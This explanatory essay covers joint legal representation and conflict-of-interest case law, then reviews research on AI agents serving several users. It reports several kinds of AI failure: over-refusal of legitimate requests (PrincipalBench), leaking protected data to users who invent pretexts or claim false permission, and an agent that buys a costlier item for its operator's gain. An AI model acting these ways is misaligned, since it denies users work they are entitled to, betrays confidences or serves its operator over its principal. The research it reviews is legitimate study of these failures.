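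### *Cuyler v. Sullivan*

Ana and Ben would probably not object before trial, since they chose to share a lawyer. John Sullivan didn't object either. Pennsylvania charged him and two other men with murdering a labor official and his companion at a Teamsters office in Philadelphia. His co-defendants had hired two private lawyers, and Sullivan accepted the same lawyers because he could not afford his own.

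The state tried Sullivan first, relying mainly on a janitor who had seen all three men in the building shortly before the shooting. His lawyers presented no evidence, and the jury sentenced him to life in prison. Juries in separate trials acquitted the other two. One of the lawyers, Peruto, later testified that he had not wanted to put on a defense because it would expose witnesses needed for the other trials. The other, DiBona, said he had encouraged Sullivan to testify. There was also evidence that Sullivan did not want to testify because cross-examination might have revealed an affair.

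Powell, now writing for the majority, held that a judge need not ask about joint representation unless the judge knows or reasonably should know of a particular conflict. A defendant who did not object at trial must show "that an actual conflict of interest adversely affected his lawyer's performance," but does not have to show that the verdict would have been different. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to apply this test to the lawyers' conflicting accounts.

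Two justices wanted more protection for defendants. Justice Brennan thought the judge must warn co-defendants about the risks, because most do not know their rights. Without a warning, Brennan would have presumed that a significant possibility of conflict harmed the defense, and required the state to prove otherwise. Justice Marshall thought an actual conflict should be enough, because he considered it too speculative to ask how the lawyer would have performed with only one client.

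Marshall's objection is strongest when the harm is a plea deal that nobody pursued. Suppose a prosecutor emails the joint lawyer offering Ana six months if she testifies against Ben, the lawyer ignores the email, and a jury convicts her. She has good evidence that the lawyer put Ben's interests ahead of hers. If the prosecutor was willing to deal but never made an offer, she would have to show that the lawyer failed to ask for one because of Ben, and the lawyer might answer that asking would have looked weak. The *Holloway* majority had itself called it "virtually impossible" to assess how a conflict affects plea negotiations.

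### *Mickens v. Taylor*

In *Mickens v. Taylor* (2002), the judge had reason to know about the conflict and did nothing. Bryan Saunders was representing a 17-year-old on assault and weapons charges when someone killed the boy. A Virginia juvenile court judge dismissed the charges on a docket sheet that listed Saunders as the boy's lawyer. Three days later, the same judge appointed Saunders to defend Walter Mickens, who was accused of the murder. Saunders didn't tell Mickens or his own co-counsel about the earlier case. A jury convicted Mickens and sentenced him to death. His later lawyers learned of the conflict only because a clerk gave them the victim's file by mistake.

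Mickens argued that the judge's failure to ask about the conflict should entitle him to a new trial without proof that it affected Saunders's work. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Scalia reasoned that a judge's silence does not make a conflict more likely to have damaged the defense. He also saw no need to overturn convictions to make judges do their duty.

The federal trial court found that Saunders's brief work for the victim had no effect on the trial. Justice Kennedy stressed that Mickens insisted on testifying that he had never met the victim, which ruled out arguing that they had consensual sex. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought that a lawyer with no conflict might have won Mickens's confidence and persuaded him to drop the denial. Dropping it could have saved his life, because the death penalty depended on a finding of forcible sodomy.

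Mickens did not know about the conflict, so it could not have made him distrust Saunders. Stevens's argument therefore depends on Saunders having been less open or less thorough because he was hiding something. That is plausible, but a court could hardly test it years later.

Although *Mickens* did not involve co-defendants, it affects them because it covers judges who fail to ask about an obvious conflict. If a judge sees one lawyer representing both Ana and Ben and doesn't ask about a conflict, Ana still has to meet the *Sullivan* test. Scalia left open whether that test applies to conflicts with former clients. The Fifth Circuit had already limited it to lawyers with several clients. For other conflicts, that court applied the ordinary test for bad lawyering from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), which is harder for defendants to meet.

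| Situation | What the defendant must prove to overturn the conviction |
|---|---|
| The defense objects in time to sharing a lawyer, and the judge neither appoints separate lawyers nor looks into the risk | Nothing more (*Holloway*) |
| Co-defendants share a lawyer and nobody objects | An actual conflict that adversely affected the lawyer's performance (*Sullivan*) |
| Nobody objects, but the judge knew or should have known of the conflict | The same as in *Sullivan* (*Mickens*) |
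| The conflict comes from something other than having several clients, such as the lawyer's finances | Courts differ; the Fifth Circuit applies *Strickland* |
| The lawyer had no conflict but did poor work | Deficient work, and a reasonable probability of a different result without it (*Strickland*) |

### The Rule 44(c) hearing

In federal court, the judge would have to look into the problem even if Ana and Ben did not raise it. Rule 44(c) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure applies when defendants who are charged together or joined for trial share a lawyer or have lawyers from the same firm. The judge must promptly ask about the arrangement and personally tell each defendant about the right to effective assistance of counsel, including a separate lawyer. Unless there is good cause to believe that no conflict is likely, the judge must also take steps to protect that right, such as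 ordering separate lawyers.

The majority in *Sullivan* approved of this practice but did not think the Constitution required it. A state judge therefore does not have to hold such a hearing unless state law requires one or the judge has reason to suspect a conflict.

Lawyers often call the federal hearing a *Curcio* hearing, after a 1982 Second Circuit decision. At a useful one, the judge would speak to Ana directly and ask her to describe the risks in her own words, because a nervous defendant will say yes to almost anything. The judge might ask:

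- whether she understands that this lawyer cannot advise her to testify against Ben
- who is paying the lawyer
- whether she has talked to any other lawyer about the arrangement
- whether she wants more time to decide

The judge cannot safely ask Ana what she knows about the source code. Her answer could incriminate her or reveal the defense strategy, and the *Holloway* majority pointed out that the same judge may later have to sentence her. Marshall thought that a defendant could not give up all later claims about a conflict, because of these limits and because the hearing takes place early in the case. A separate lawyer could ask Ana those questions in private, and paying one for two hours would probably protect her better than a longer hearing.

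### *Wheat v. United States*

A defendant who understands the risks may still want the shared lawyer, but the judge can refuse. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed such a refusal in *Wheat v. United States* (1988). Prosecutors had charged Mark Wheat with storing and selling marijuana for a large smuggling ring. The lawyer Eugene Iredale had won an acquittal on drug charges for Juvenal Gomez-Barajas, an alleged leader of the ring, and had negotiated a guilty plea for a lesser member, Javier Bravo. Two court days before his trial, Wheat asked for Iredale to represent him too. All three men agreed to waive any objection to the conflict.

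The prosecutor objected on two grounds. Gomez-Barajas had offered to plead guilty to other charges, but the court had not yet accepted the plea. If it fell through, Wheat might have to testify at his trial. The government also wanted Bravo to testify against Wheat, and offered to soften its position at Bravo's sentencing in return. In either case, Iredale could not properly cross-examine his own client. The trial judge refused to let Iredale represent Wheat, and a jury convicted Wheat.

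The Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that courts must presume in favor of the defendant's chosen lawyer, but held that "a serious potential for conflict" can overcome the presumption. He gave trial judges wide latitude because they have to guess before trial how co-defendants' interests will develop. He also thought that a defendant whose waiver is accepted may later appeal, claiming a bad defense, and that the lawyers most willing to get waivers may be the least careful in explaining them.

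Marshall, dissenting, argued that the feared conflicts were imaginary. Bravo did not know Wheat, and he testified at the trial about a shipment in which Wheat had no part. Wheat's lawyer asked him no questions. Even if Bravo had been an important witness, Wheat already had another lawyer who could have cross-examined him. Stevens, in a separate dissent, agreed that trial judges need discretion but thought this one had abused it, because Wheat had received independent advice about the waiver.

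Marshall also suspected that the prosecutor had created the conflict. During Bravo's plea negotiations, the prosecutor had never asked him to testify, and sought his testimony only after learning that Wheat wanted Iredale. Iredale told the Los Angeles Times after the ruling that prosecutors could now "dictate an accused's choice of counsel." Rehnquist had acknowledged the danger and told trial judges to take it into account.

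That may not be much of a safeguard, because an honest offer and a tactical one can look the same. If Ana and Ben are both staying silent, the prosecutor can offer Ana six months and then tell the judge that their lawyer has a conflict. The conflict would be real, and Ana does need independent advice on the offer. But with separate lawyers, Ana and Ben are more likely to testify against each other and serve two years each. Marshall wanted trial judges to record their findings and appeals courts to review them closely. That would at least make a prosecutor explain why a witness became important the same week the defendant changed lawyers.

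### Appealing the loss of a lawyer

A defendant whose lawyer is disqualified over a conflict cannot appeal until after the trial. In *Flanagan v. United States* (1984), four Philadelphia police officers hired one law firm to defend them against charges of violating people's civil rights. The trial judge disqualified the firm although the officers were willing to waive the conflict. The Third Circuit upheld the order, reasoning that a judge may refuse a waiver when an actual conflict is "very likely." The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Third Circuit should not have heard the appeal before trial, mainly because delay is especially harmful in criminal cases. It applied the same rule to civil cases a year later in *Koller*.

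In *United States v. Gonzalez-Lopez* (2006), the Court held that a defendant who appeals a conviction is entitled to a new trial if the judge wrongly denied them their chosen lawyer, even without proof that the lawyer would have done better. But *Wheat* gives trial judges so much latitude that a defendant barred from sharing a lawyer will rarely be able to show that the judge was wrong.

### The Georgia electors

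Rule 44(c) applies only once prosecutors have charged someone. Co-clients may need separate advice earlier, because a witness who cooperates during the investigation may avoid charges. *Joint Representation Ethics Lessons From Ga. Electors Case* (Gerzhoy and Wynn, 2023) describes such a case in Georgia. In December 2020, 16 people selected by Donald Trump's campaign signed a certificate claiming that he had won the state's electoral votes, although Joe Biden had won them. Fulton County District Attorney Fani Willis opened a criminal investigation the next year. Two lawyers, Kimberly Debrow and Holly Pierson, represented 11 of the electors.

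Willis argued that one of the 11, state Republican chairman David Shafer, was in a different position from the rest. In November 2022 a judge agreed, because Shafer had helped organize the group and communicated with other important figures in the investigation. Pierson kept Shafer as a client, and Debrow kept the other ten.

In July 2022, the judge had also ordered the lawyers to talk to their clients about possible immunity, a promise not to prosecute them in return for cooperation. According to Willis, the lawyers reported that nobody was interested. When her office interviewed some of the electors in April 2023, they allegedly said they had never heard of the possibility. Some also accused another of Debrow's clients of breaking the law in ways that did not involve them. On April 18, Willis asked the court to bar Debrow from representing any of the ten, although each had agreed in writing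 to share her.

These were a prosecutor's allegations, and Gerzhoy and Wynn think the motion was probably part of a strategy to win plea deals and cooperation. But a tactical motive would not remove the conflict. If one client had accused another of a crime, Debrow could not advise the accuser to testify without harming the accused. Gerzhoy and Wynn doubt that any consent could cure this. They add that if the lawyers did hide a chance of immunity, that was a fundamental breach of duty, much worse than a conflict. Debrow also still owed confidentiality to Shafer, a former client, so she could not use what she had learned from him to help the ten.

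In August 2023 a grand jury indicted Shafer and two other electors, along with Trump and others. A new prosecutor dropped the case in November 2025.

The lawyers could have avoided much of this when the judge raised immunity in July 2022 by having each elector see a separate lawyer for an hour or two about immunity alone. The cost would have been small compared with the risk of a criminal charge. Any elector who then chose to testify against another would have needed a new lawyer for the rest of the case, and Debrow and Pierson would probably have had to stop representing the others as well.

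## How AI agents behave when they serve several users

Ana and Ben's company could now add an AI agent to its team chat, where any employee can ask it to draft a document, look up a record or find a meeting time. The agent is a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from huge amounts of text, connected to tools such as calendars and files. If both founders give it instructions, both are its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. Like their joint lawyer, it can then have information about Ben that Ana lacks and a document to draft for both.

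### Models trained for one user

Chat models receive a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The basic format has a system role for standing instructions, an assistant role for the model's replies, and one user role for everybody else. If Ana and Ben both write to the agent, the software typically merges their messages under the user role and puts each sender's name in front of the text. The model has to work out from the text alone who wants what and who may see what. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a format that gives each person a separate role. None of the interfaces they tested offered that format.

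Training reinforces the assumption of a single user. Developers first train a model on examples that pair a prompt with one good response, then usually train it further with a reward that rates each response with a single number, based on which responses people preferred. Neither step accounts for a response that is good for one user and bad for another.

### A formula for several principals

Yang and colleagues, who published their study in April 2026 and have since revised it, treat the agent's task as a constrained optimization problem. Each user has an authority level, a private context that the agent sees only when the user shares it, and a utility function U, which measures how well an action serves that user. The agent should choose the action a that maximizes

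w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

where each weight w sets how much that user counts. The agent may choose only among actions that a written policy allows. It may not satisfy a junior user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior one, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorizes. A large benefit to Ana therefore cannot justify a forbidden disclosure.

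Suppose the founders ask the agent whether Ben should earn his shares over three years or four. Four years is worth 10 points to Ana and 4 to Ben, and three years is worth 6 to Ana and 9 to Ben. With equal weights, three years wins by 15 points to 14. If Ana counts double, four years wins by 24 to 21. The founders can't use the formula to settle the dispute until somebody chooses the weights, and they would probably disagree about those too. Yang and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, so their tests measure whether a model follows a stated policy, not whether it balances competing wishes fairly.

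### Why users might misstate what they want

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an earlier version of the problem, in which a robot learns what people want by watching them. One person teaching the robot has no reason to mislead it, but with several people the robot maximizes the group's total, so each of them may gain by exaggerating. Ana could pretend that three years is worth only 4 points to her. Four years would then appear to win by 14 to 13, and she would get her preferred schedule although the founders together would be a point worse off.

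Fickinger and colleagues adapted a 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard to show how hard this is to prevent. Suppose people care much more about what the robot does later than about what happens while they teach it. Then any method that doesn't use chance must allow only two outcomes, let one person decide, or risk leaving someone without a strategy that is best whatever the others do. With two outcomes, people can simply vote, and nobody gains by voting for the one they like less, but most decisions have more than two.

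In another simulation, two people moved around a small grid while a robot inferred one set of preferences from both paths. When the first person's preferences overlapped with the second's, the second did best by taking the path they really preferred. But when the first cared only about something the second did not value, the second did better by taking a misleading path.

People have less reason to lie if teaching the robot has real consequences. In another model, people operate the robot for several rounds and keep the reward from each round, and the robot then acts once on the option that most of them favored. Anyone faking a preference has to use rounds on an option they like less. If everyone's favorite is worth less than 0.9 to them and beats their next choice by more than 0.3, honesty is the best strategy once each person has more than six rounds. In a follow-up with the same main title,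 Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) presented a method that has this property without making one person a dictator or limiting the group to two outcomes.

These are small mathematical models, but an agent in a team chat seems closer to the vulnerable case. Ana loses nothing by typing that she could never accept three years. Yang and colleagues included simulated users who lie about their permissions, but they did not measure how often people exaggerate their wishes.

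### Three tests for 26 models

Yang and colleagues turned their formula into a benchmark called Muses-Bench and ran 26 models through three kinds of workplace scenario:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive tells the agent to stop developing a new model, and an engineer tells it to continue. The agent must choose which requests to accept, with higher authority winning any conflict, and then carry them out.
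- **Access control.** The agent guards a resource such as a salary database and has a list of who may see it. Unauthorized users try to get in, sometimes by claiming false permission, applying pressure or playing a role.
- **Scheduling.** The agent has to find a meeting time that suits everyone required to attend. In half the cases, people reveal some of their constraints only if it asks.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the users in the access-control and scheduling tests. Each user had a job, a temperament and an attitude to security, such as strict or relaxed.

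The access-control test has two scores because an agent that refused everyone would never leak anything. The privacy score measures how often unauthorized users did not get protected information, and the service score measures how often authorized users got what they asked for. The table gives both scores out of 100, along with the percentage of meetings the model scheduled successfully.

| Model | Privacy | Service to authorized users | Meetings scheduled |
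|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |

GPT-5.2 looks perfect on privacy alone, but it failed authorized users almost four times in ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them but leaked much more. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did well on both privacy and serving authorized users, and had the best average of the 26 models across all the tests.

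### When instructions conflict

Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 91.2 for GLM-5.3, from 94.2 to 86.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 86 to 62 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The conflict between users does not explain all of this drop. Yang and colleagues retested four models on the top-ranked user's request from each conflict scenario, with no other users present. Qwen3-30B improved from 60.2 to 71.2 and GPT-4o mini from 49.7 to 55.5, so the other users had lowered their scores. GPT-5.2 barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse without the other users, falling from 73.6 to 66.5, although it scored 87.3 on single requests from the scenarios without conflicts. The requests in the conflict scenarios were probably just harder, at least for that model.

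The researchers also tried giving the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models that authority did not depend on title. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests it relied partly on its expectations about seniority.

### Ten rounds of questions

Most models became worse at protecting information as a conversation continued. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth round and stayed there. In one conversation, Haiku refused a user access to a protected vault, then revealed a secret session ID after the user invented a pretext. It still stated that direct access to the vault was prohibited, as if the rule covered the vault but not the information inside it.

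The presence of other users can make an agent better or worse at protecting privacy. Yang and colleagues reran the conversations with only the attacker and the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell 20.2 points over the conversation in a group, but only 6.6 points when it was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in a group, but it leaked in 32% of the conversations when it was alone with the attacker. Its score for serving authorized users rose from 60.3 to 99.5 when they were alone with it. GPT-5.2 seems to be more cautious in a group, which would explain both its perfect privacy score and its poor service score there.

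### Scheduling, and how far to trust the scores

Even GLM-5.3 failed to schedule a meeting in one case out of five, and success rates fell as groups grew from 2 people to 20. In one conversation, Llama 3 70B announced that the group had agreed to meet on Wednesday at 10:30, although a required participant had just said he was free that day only at 11:00 or 14:00.

The main difficulty was keeping track of several people. When a single organizer answered for everyone and the calendars and constraints stayed the same, success rose by 15 to 32 points for each of the four models tested.

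People hired through Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, checked 60 of the access-control and scheduling cases. Three people rated each case on a five-point scale. The average plausibility rating was 4.18, and in 94% of the ratings, the rater agreed that the agent's response had broken the stated policy or missed its goal. The raters did not check any of the conflicting-instruction cases.

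The scheduling scores also depend on which model plays the users. When GPT-4o mini replaced DeepSeek in that role, success fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model being tested and on how much the users revealed at the start. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent would fail in a real office.

No user in the three scenarios confides something that another user has a strong claim to know, as Ben did when he called the lawyer. The access-control test comes closest, but there the agent has a list that determines who may know what.

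### Speaking for one person in a group

A company might instead give each employee a personal agent that speaks for that employee in the team chat. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *MuPPET* with 562 simulated workplace conversations. The agent has notes from earlier private conversations with its user, including sensitive facts about health, family or immigration status. A colleague then asks a question in the group chat, such as whether the user can take on extra work, and a careless answer could reveal those facts. A good answer would mention that the user prefers a lighter schedule but not the illness behind that preference.

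The researchers compared replies to the whole group with private replies to the person asking, and in both cases told the agent who should not receive the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of private replies and 27% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. Without that warning, GPT-5.5 leaked it to the group in 49% of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%.

A strict privacy instruction cut GPT-5.5's leak rate from 49% to 9%, but it also cut the share of replies that used the user's preferences from 82% to 66%. Ruzzetti and colleagues then separately asked the models who was in the conversation and what the group should hear. The smaller Llama models often lost track of who was present. The two strongest models often answered these questions correctly about conversations in which they had leaked private information, so better privacy instructions might not be enough.

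### Loyalty to one principal against an outsider

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested agents that act for one person and deal with somebody outside, which is closer to having your own lawyer than to sharing one. In one example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000 and knows that the owner would accept $12,000, and the buyer asks for the lowest price. The agent should keep the $12,000 figure secret but still do what the owner asks. Li works at Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells an agent that handles phone disputes for customers.

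On the PrincipalBench test, 13 models fell into two main groups. Nine failed their principal in fewer than 20% of runs. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, nearly always by refusing legitimate requests and hardly ever by leaking. GLM-4.6 was between the groups, at 46%.

Li and Shi wrote seven rules for the agents, such as treating the outsider as a stranger whose claims nobody can check. In single runs, Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25% to 12% with the rules, while GPT-5's rose from 63% to 71%. The rules also made agents mistake their own principal for the stranger. On 12 test items designed to provoke this mistake, an agent following the rules refused the principal's legitimate request nine times. Labeling each message with its author cut the refusals to three, so some of these failures may come from a chat format that doesn't identify the speaker.

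The instructions and extra training that Li and Shi tried mostly reduced leaks but increased refusals, and no version of an agent had low rates of both. They argue that this trade-off is structural. GLM-5.3's scores in the access-control test suggest that it may not be so general. However, the agent in that test is told exactly who may know what, while an agent selling a car has to judge which requests are legitimate.

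Li and Shi also cite Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that training the previous version to practice business skills and resist hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Without that practice, Opus 4.8 was more honest, but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

PrincipalBench used a language model to play the outsider, and other models judged the results. Human negotiators might find weaknesses that a scripted opponent misses.

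### Enforcing the rules outside the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, moved several of these decisions out of the model and into its harness, the software that runs the model and delivers its messages. Their system works in four steps:

1. Before the conversation starts, a gatekeeper program records what each user may see.
2. A mediator, which is itself a language model, plans how to treat each user. The rules it receives fix who has priority and who may see the resource, and it cannot change them.
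3. A separate copy of the model writes to each user and sees only that user's side of the conversation.
4. A checking program searches every reply for protected text. If the recipient may not see that text, the program replaces the reply with a standard refusal.

Fan and colleagues tested four models on Muses-Bench. With the harness, none of them disclosed protected text to an unauthorized user. Scores for service to authorized users rose by 28 to 39 points, with DeepSeek V4 Pro going from 59.7 to 98.9 and GPT-4.1 nano from 25.7 to 58.9. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 31% to 78%.

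The perfect privacy score overstates how well the harness protects privacy, because the checking program and the benchmark search for the same strings of text. Before the check, DeepSeek's replies scored 93.2 on privacy, only slightly above the 92.6 it got without the harness. The program also catches only what has been listed in advance. Even if the company had listed the name of Ben's new employer, the program would let through a reply telling Ana that "Ben will be working for a rival", and nobody could have listed the job before Ben mentioned it.

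The accuracy gains raise a similar question, since the harness uses the benchmark's own checks to find mistakes and sends the reply back for correction. But when users' instructions did not conflict, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose from 42% to 83% before any correction, and to 91% after it. Giving each user a separate writer and a clear plan therefore seems to have produced most of the improvement.

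Simpler filters have not always helped. When Yang and colleagues removed every request except those from the highest-ranked users, GPT-4o mini scored 15.3 points higher, but Qwen3-30B scored 5.2 points lower, possibly because the filter removed context it needed.

The harness needs many more model calls than a single agent because it writes to each user separately. But it writes the replies in parallel, and with DeepSeek it finished 11% sooner than the single agent.

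Harness-MU also depends on one user outranking another. Its mediator has instructions to follow the highest-ranked users and to put off anyone below them whose request conflicts with theirs. Ana and Ben have equal authority, so if she wants four years and he wants three, it has instructions to follow both.

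## What the co-client rules would require of an AI agent

Suppose Ana and Ben ask an AI agent, instead of a lawyer, to draft their founders' agreement. It talks to them together in one chat and to each of them in a private chat. In his private chat, Ben writes that he has agreed to work for a competitor and that Ana mustn't know. The rules of professional conduct bind lawyers and not software, but Ana needs to know about Ben's plan as much as she would if a lawyer were drafting the agreement.

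Scholars who write about loyalty in AI mostly ask whether an agent will favor the company that runs it over its user. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) asks what should happen when two users' interests conflict but leaves the question open, and Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) reserves it for later work. The protocol below and the case for each part of it are therefore extrapolated from the rules for lawyers. Neither scholar proposes the protocol, and nobody has tested it.

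### A protocol for the founders' agent

1. Before the founders discuss the agreement, the agent tells both of them in the chat that it serves them equally and will share whatever matters to the agreement, including what they write in private. It also tells them who else can read the conversation. It starts work only after each has replied.
2. The software repeats the sharing rule above the text box in each private window.
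3. If a founder writes something in private that matters to the agreement, the agent shares it. If the founder objects, the agent tells both that it has paused, and the founder has a day to tell the other. After that, the software forwards the founder's own message. Work resumes only if both founders then ask for it.
4. If the founders never agreed to sharing, the agent forwards nothing and stops work for both.
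5. When the agent stops, the software sends both founders the same prewritten notice, which advises each to get separate advice before signing. The agent answers no questions about the reason.
6. The founders may start a fresh copy of the agent only after both have the notice. The copy receives the draft and the shared messages as they stood before the private message.
7. When the task ends, each founder gets the shared record. The company that runs the agent closes its memory of the task and never uses it for another user or to train a model.
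8. The company tells both founders how it earns money from their use, and what it has instructed the agent to recommend.

### Consent in the chat window

A lawyer has to explain the sharing rule because a client's consent to it counts only if the client understands it. This matters even more with software. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) note in *AI loyalty* that most people ignore an assistant's terms of use. They also doubt that declaring a conflict of interest there helps anyone, because companies will either bury the declaration or repeat it until users stop noticing. Users could ignore a notice above a text box too, so the protocol also makes each founder answer a question in the chat.

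A private chat window suggests that what a user types will stay private, and Yang and colleagues made privacy the default in their workplace tests. That default suits an agent that guards a salary database, but co-clients normally agree that their lawyer can share what each of them says with the other. Two people using an agent to write one contract need to know which default applies before they type anything.

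Kolt considers it highly impractical, if not impossible, to get informed and specific consent from all of an agent's principals, who could number in the thousands or millions. This is a good objection for a public chatbot, but Ben's secret affects only the two people who share his task.

A lawyer who hears "this is just between us" can interrupt, whereas an agent receives the whole message at once. Software on Ben's device could partly make up for this by checking his message for phrases like "don't tell Ana" and asking whether he still wants to send it, but it would miss a secret that he didn't label as one.

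The agent's opening message should also warn that attorney-client privilege probably doesn't cover Ben's chat with a program that no lawyer supervises, so the founders' old employer could demand the chat in a lawsuit over the prototype. A lawyer would not need to give this warning.

### Ben's message

If the founders agreed to share information, the protocol follows the D.C. Bar's ethics committee, which held that a lawyer with such an agreement must pass the information on. The committee presumed that the clients had jointly decided that keeping one another informed mattered more than their separate confidences. That reasoning applies to an agent only if the founders actually made that decision. If their only consent is a clause in the terms of service, the agent should treat them as having no agreement about sharing.

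The agent may also misjudge what matters or report it inaccurately. For example, if Ben wrote that he "might do some work" for the competitor, the agent might tell Ana that he had joined it. Forwarding Ben's own words prevents that mistake, and pausing first lets him correct the agent if it has misunderstood him.

Without an agreement, the agent could in theory keep the secret and go on drafting. Li and Shi, who studied agents that act for one person, show why this takes more than not mentioning the secret. They distinguish between revealing a secret in conversation, only hinting at it, and putting it into a document. Suppose Ana asks for a clause banning outside work. If the agent adds an exception for "existing commitments", she may guess why. If it leaves the exception out, it helps Ben make a promise he has already broken. Either draft serves one founder at the other's expense, so the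 lawyers' reason for stopping applies to the agent too.

After the agent stops, Ana will want to know why. A lawyer can stop taking her calls, but an agent will normally answer every message. In tests by Yang and colleagues, most models protected information less well as a conversation went on. The notice should therefore be fixed text that the model cannot change.

### Restarting without the secret

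Withdrawal is expensive when the drafter is a lawyer, mostly because new lawyers have to learn the file. A fresh copy of an agent can read the file in seconds. It can also work without information about the job, because the software can return to the draft as it stood before Ben's message, whereas a lawyer who has read the message cannot unlearn it. The harness that Fan and colleagues built already does part of this by keeping each user's history separate.

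Restarting solves only the problem that the agent knows too much. The lawyers' rule also protects Ana's right to learn what affects her. A copy that has never heard of the job will draft the clause in good faith, and she will still invest $200,000 without knowing about the job. A lawyer's withdrawal warns her that something is wrong, but a silent restart does not. Ben could exploit a silent restart by asking how the clause would affect his new job, reading the answer and then pressing restart. The protocol therefore requires the notice before a restart.

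Once both founders have the notice, the low cost of running a second agent becomes an advantage. If they begin to bargain over Ben's shares, each could have their own agent to argue for them, long before the dispute would justify paying two lawyers. Ana's threat to end the arrangement would also put much less pressure on Ben, since he would no longer face a $6,000 bill for a replacement.

Two agents from one company may seem too much like two lawyers from one firm. Copies of a model don't share information in casual conversation, as colleagues might, and the company can keep their records separate from the first day, which KPMG failed to do for Prince Jefri. But the company itself could read both founders' limits. Kolt discusses a similar case, in which one company operates both a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and warns that agents might collude. Founders worried about this can use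 agents from different companies.

### What the agent remembers

The rule about former clients has two justifications, which don't apply equally well to an agent. The first is secrecy. Courts presume that a lawyer learned confidences in a related matter because asking what the lawyer learned would expose them. With an agent, an independent reviewer could read the logs in private and check what it stored about Ana and whether a later task used it. The presumption would be much less necessary, unless the company had trained a newer model on the founders' chats. A reviewer could not tell from any log what that model had absorbed. Kolt lists training new models among the extraneous purposes for which agents might use confidential information, which is why the protocol forbids it.

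The second justification, the sense of betrayal that mattered in *Brennan's*, can hardly apply to a model with millions of users. Ana's landlord, the investor and Ben may all consult the same model, and almost nobody could use it if it were banned from helping anyone against a former user. The English rule, which protects only confidential information, fits an agent better.

Ana could still be harmed, because an agent that remembered how she hesitated over a clause could coach Ben on how to question her about it. If the company closes the agent's memory when the task ends, Ben's next session can draw only on the shared record, which he could have shown to any new lawyer.

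Deleting the rest could remove evidence of harm. Lange argues that companies have a duty to monitor conversations in aggregate, because some harms build up over months and users cannot see them. He also wants companies to preserve users' history, in a portable form where possible, and acknowledges that monitoring gives a company more power over the people it observes. For a task like the founders' agreement, deletion and monitoring seem compatible, because the company can look for harm while the task is open, and two years later it does not need Ana's remarks about her savings.

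### The company behind the agent

The company that runs the agent resembles a liability insurer, which pays the defense lawyer and tells that lawyer what to do. The company may instruct the agent through a system prompt, which users usually don't see. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

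The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that a shopping service called Daydream takes a 20% commission on sales, and suggests that Amazon may have to show that its shopping agent, Rufus, doesn't favor Amazon's own goods. The equivalent for the founders would be an agent that recommends a company-formation package because its seller pays a commission.

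Courts let insurers pay for the defense because the lawyer can refuse instructions that harm the insured, and could lose their license for following them. An agent whose payer writes its instructions has no comparable independence, so the duty has to fall on the company. Lange places it on whichever business controls the relevant decision. Under his version of fiduciary law, a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralize the conflict, for example by separating the staff accountable for user engagement from those who design the agent's behavior. If that fails, it must stop the activity.

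Aguirre and colleagues would remove much of the conflict by changing how the company earns money. If its income comes from people using the assistant, through a subscription or the sale of a phone, it gains less by influencing what the assistant recommends. This would help Ana and Ben, unless one of them pays the whole subscription and expects better service.

Unlike the founders, a support engineer whom the company hires and gives access to the agent is in the position of an employee talking to the company's lawyer. The company can rank the agent's users so that its instructions prevail over hers. She therefore needs an *Upjohn* warning instead of the co-client protocol. The warning would tell her that the agent works for the company and that the company may read what she writes. She needs this warning because the ranking only determines whose instructions the agent follows and does not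 inform her that hers come last.

### Fiduciary duties for AI and their critics

Several scholars want to apply fiduciary law to AI because users depend on decisions they can't inspect. Aguirre and colleagues call a system loyal to the degree its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes them visible and puts the user's interests first. They think such a system could be more loyal than a human professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride of its own. But they concede that the term would fit a system serving a group less well, because someone would have to decide how to combine the members' preferences.

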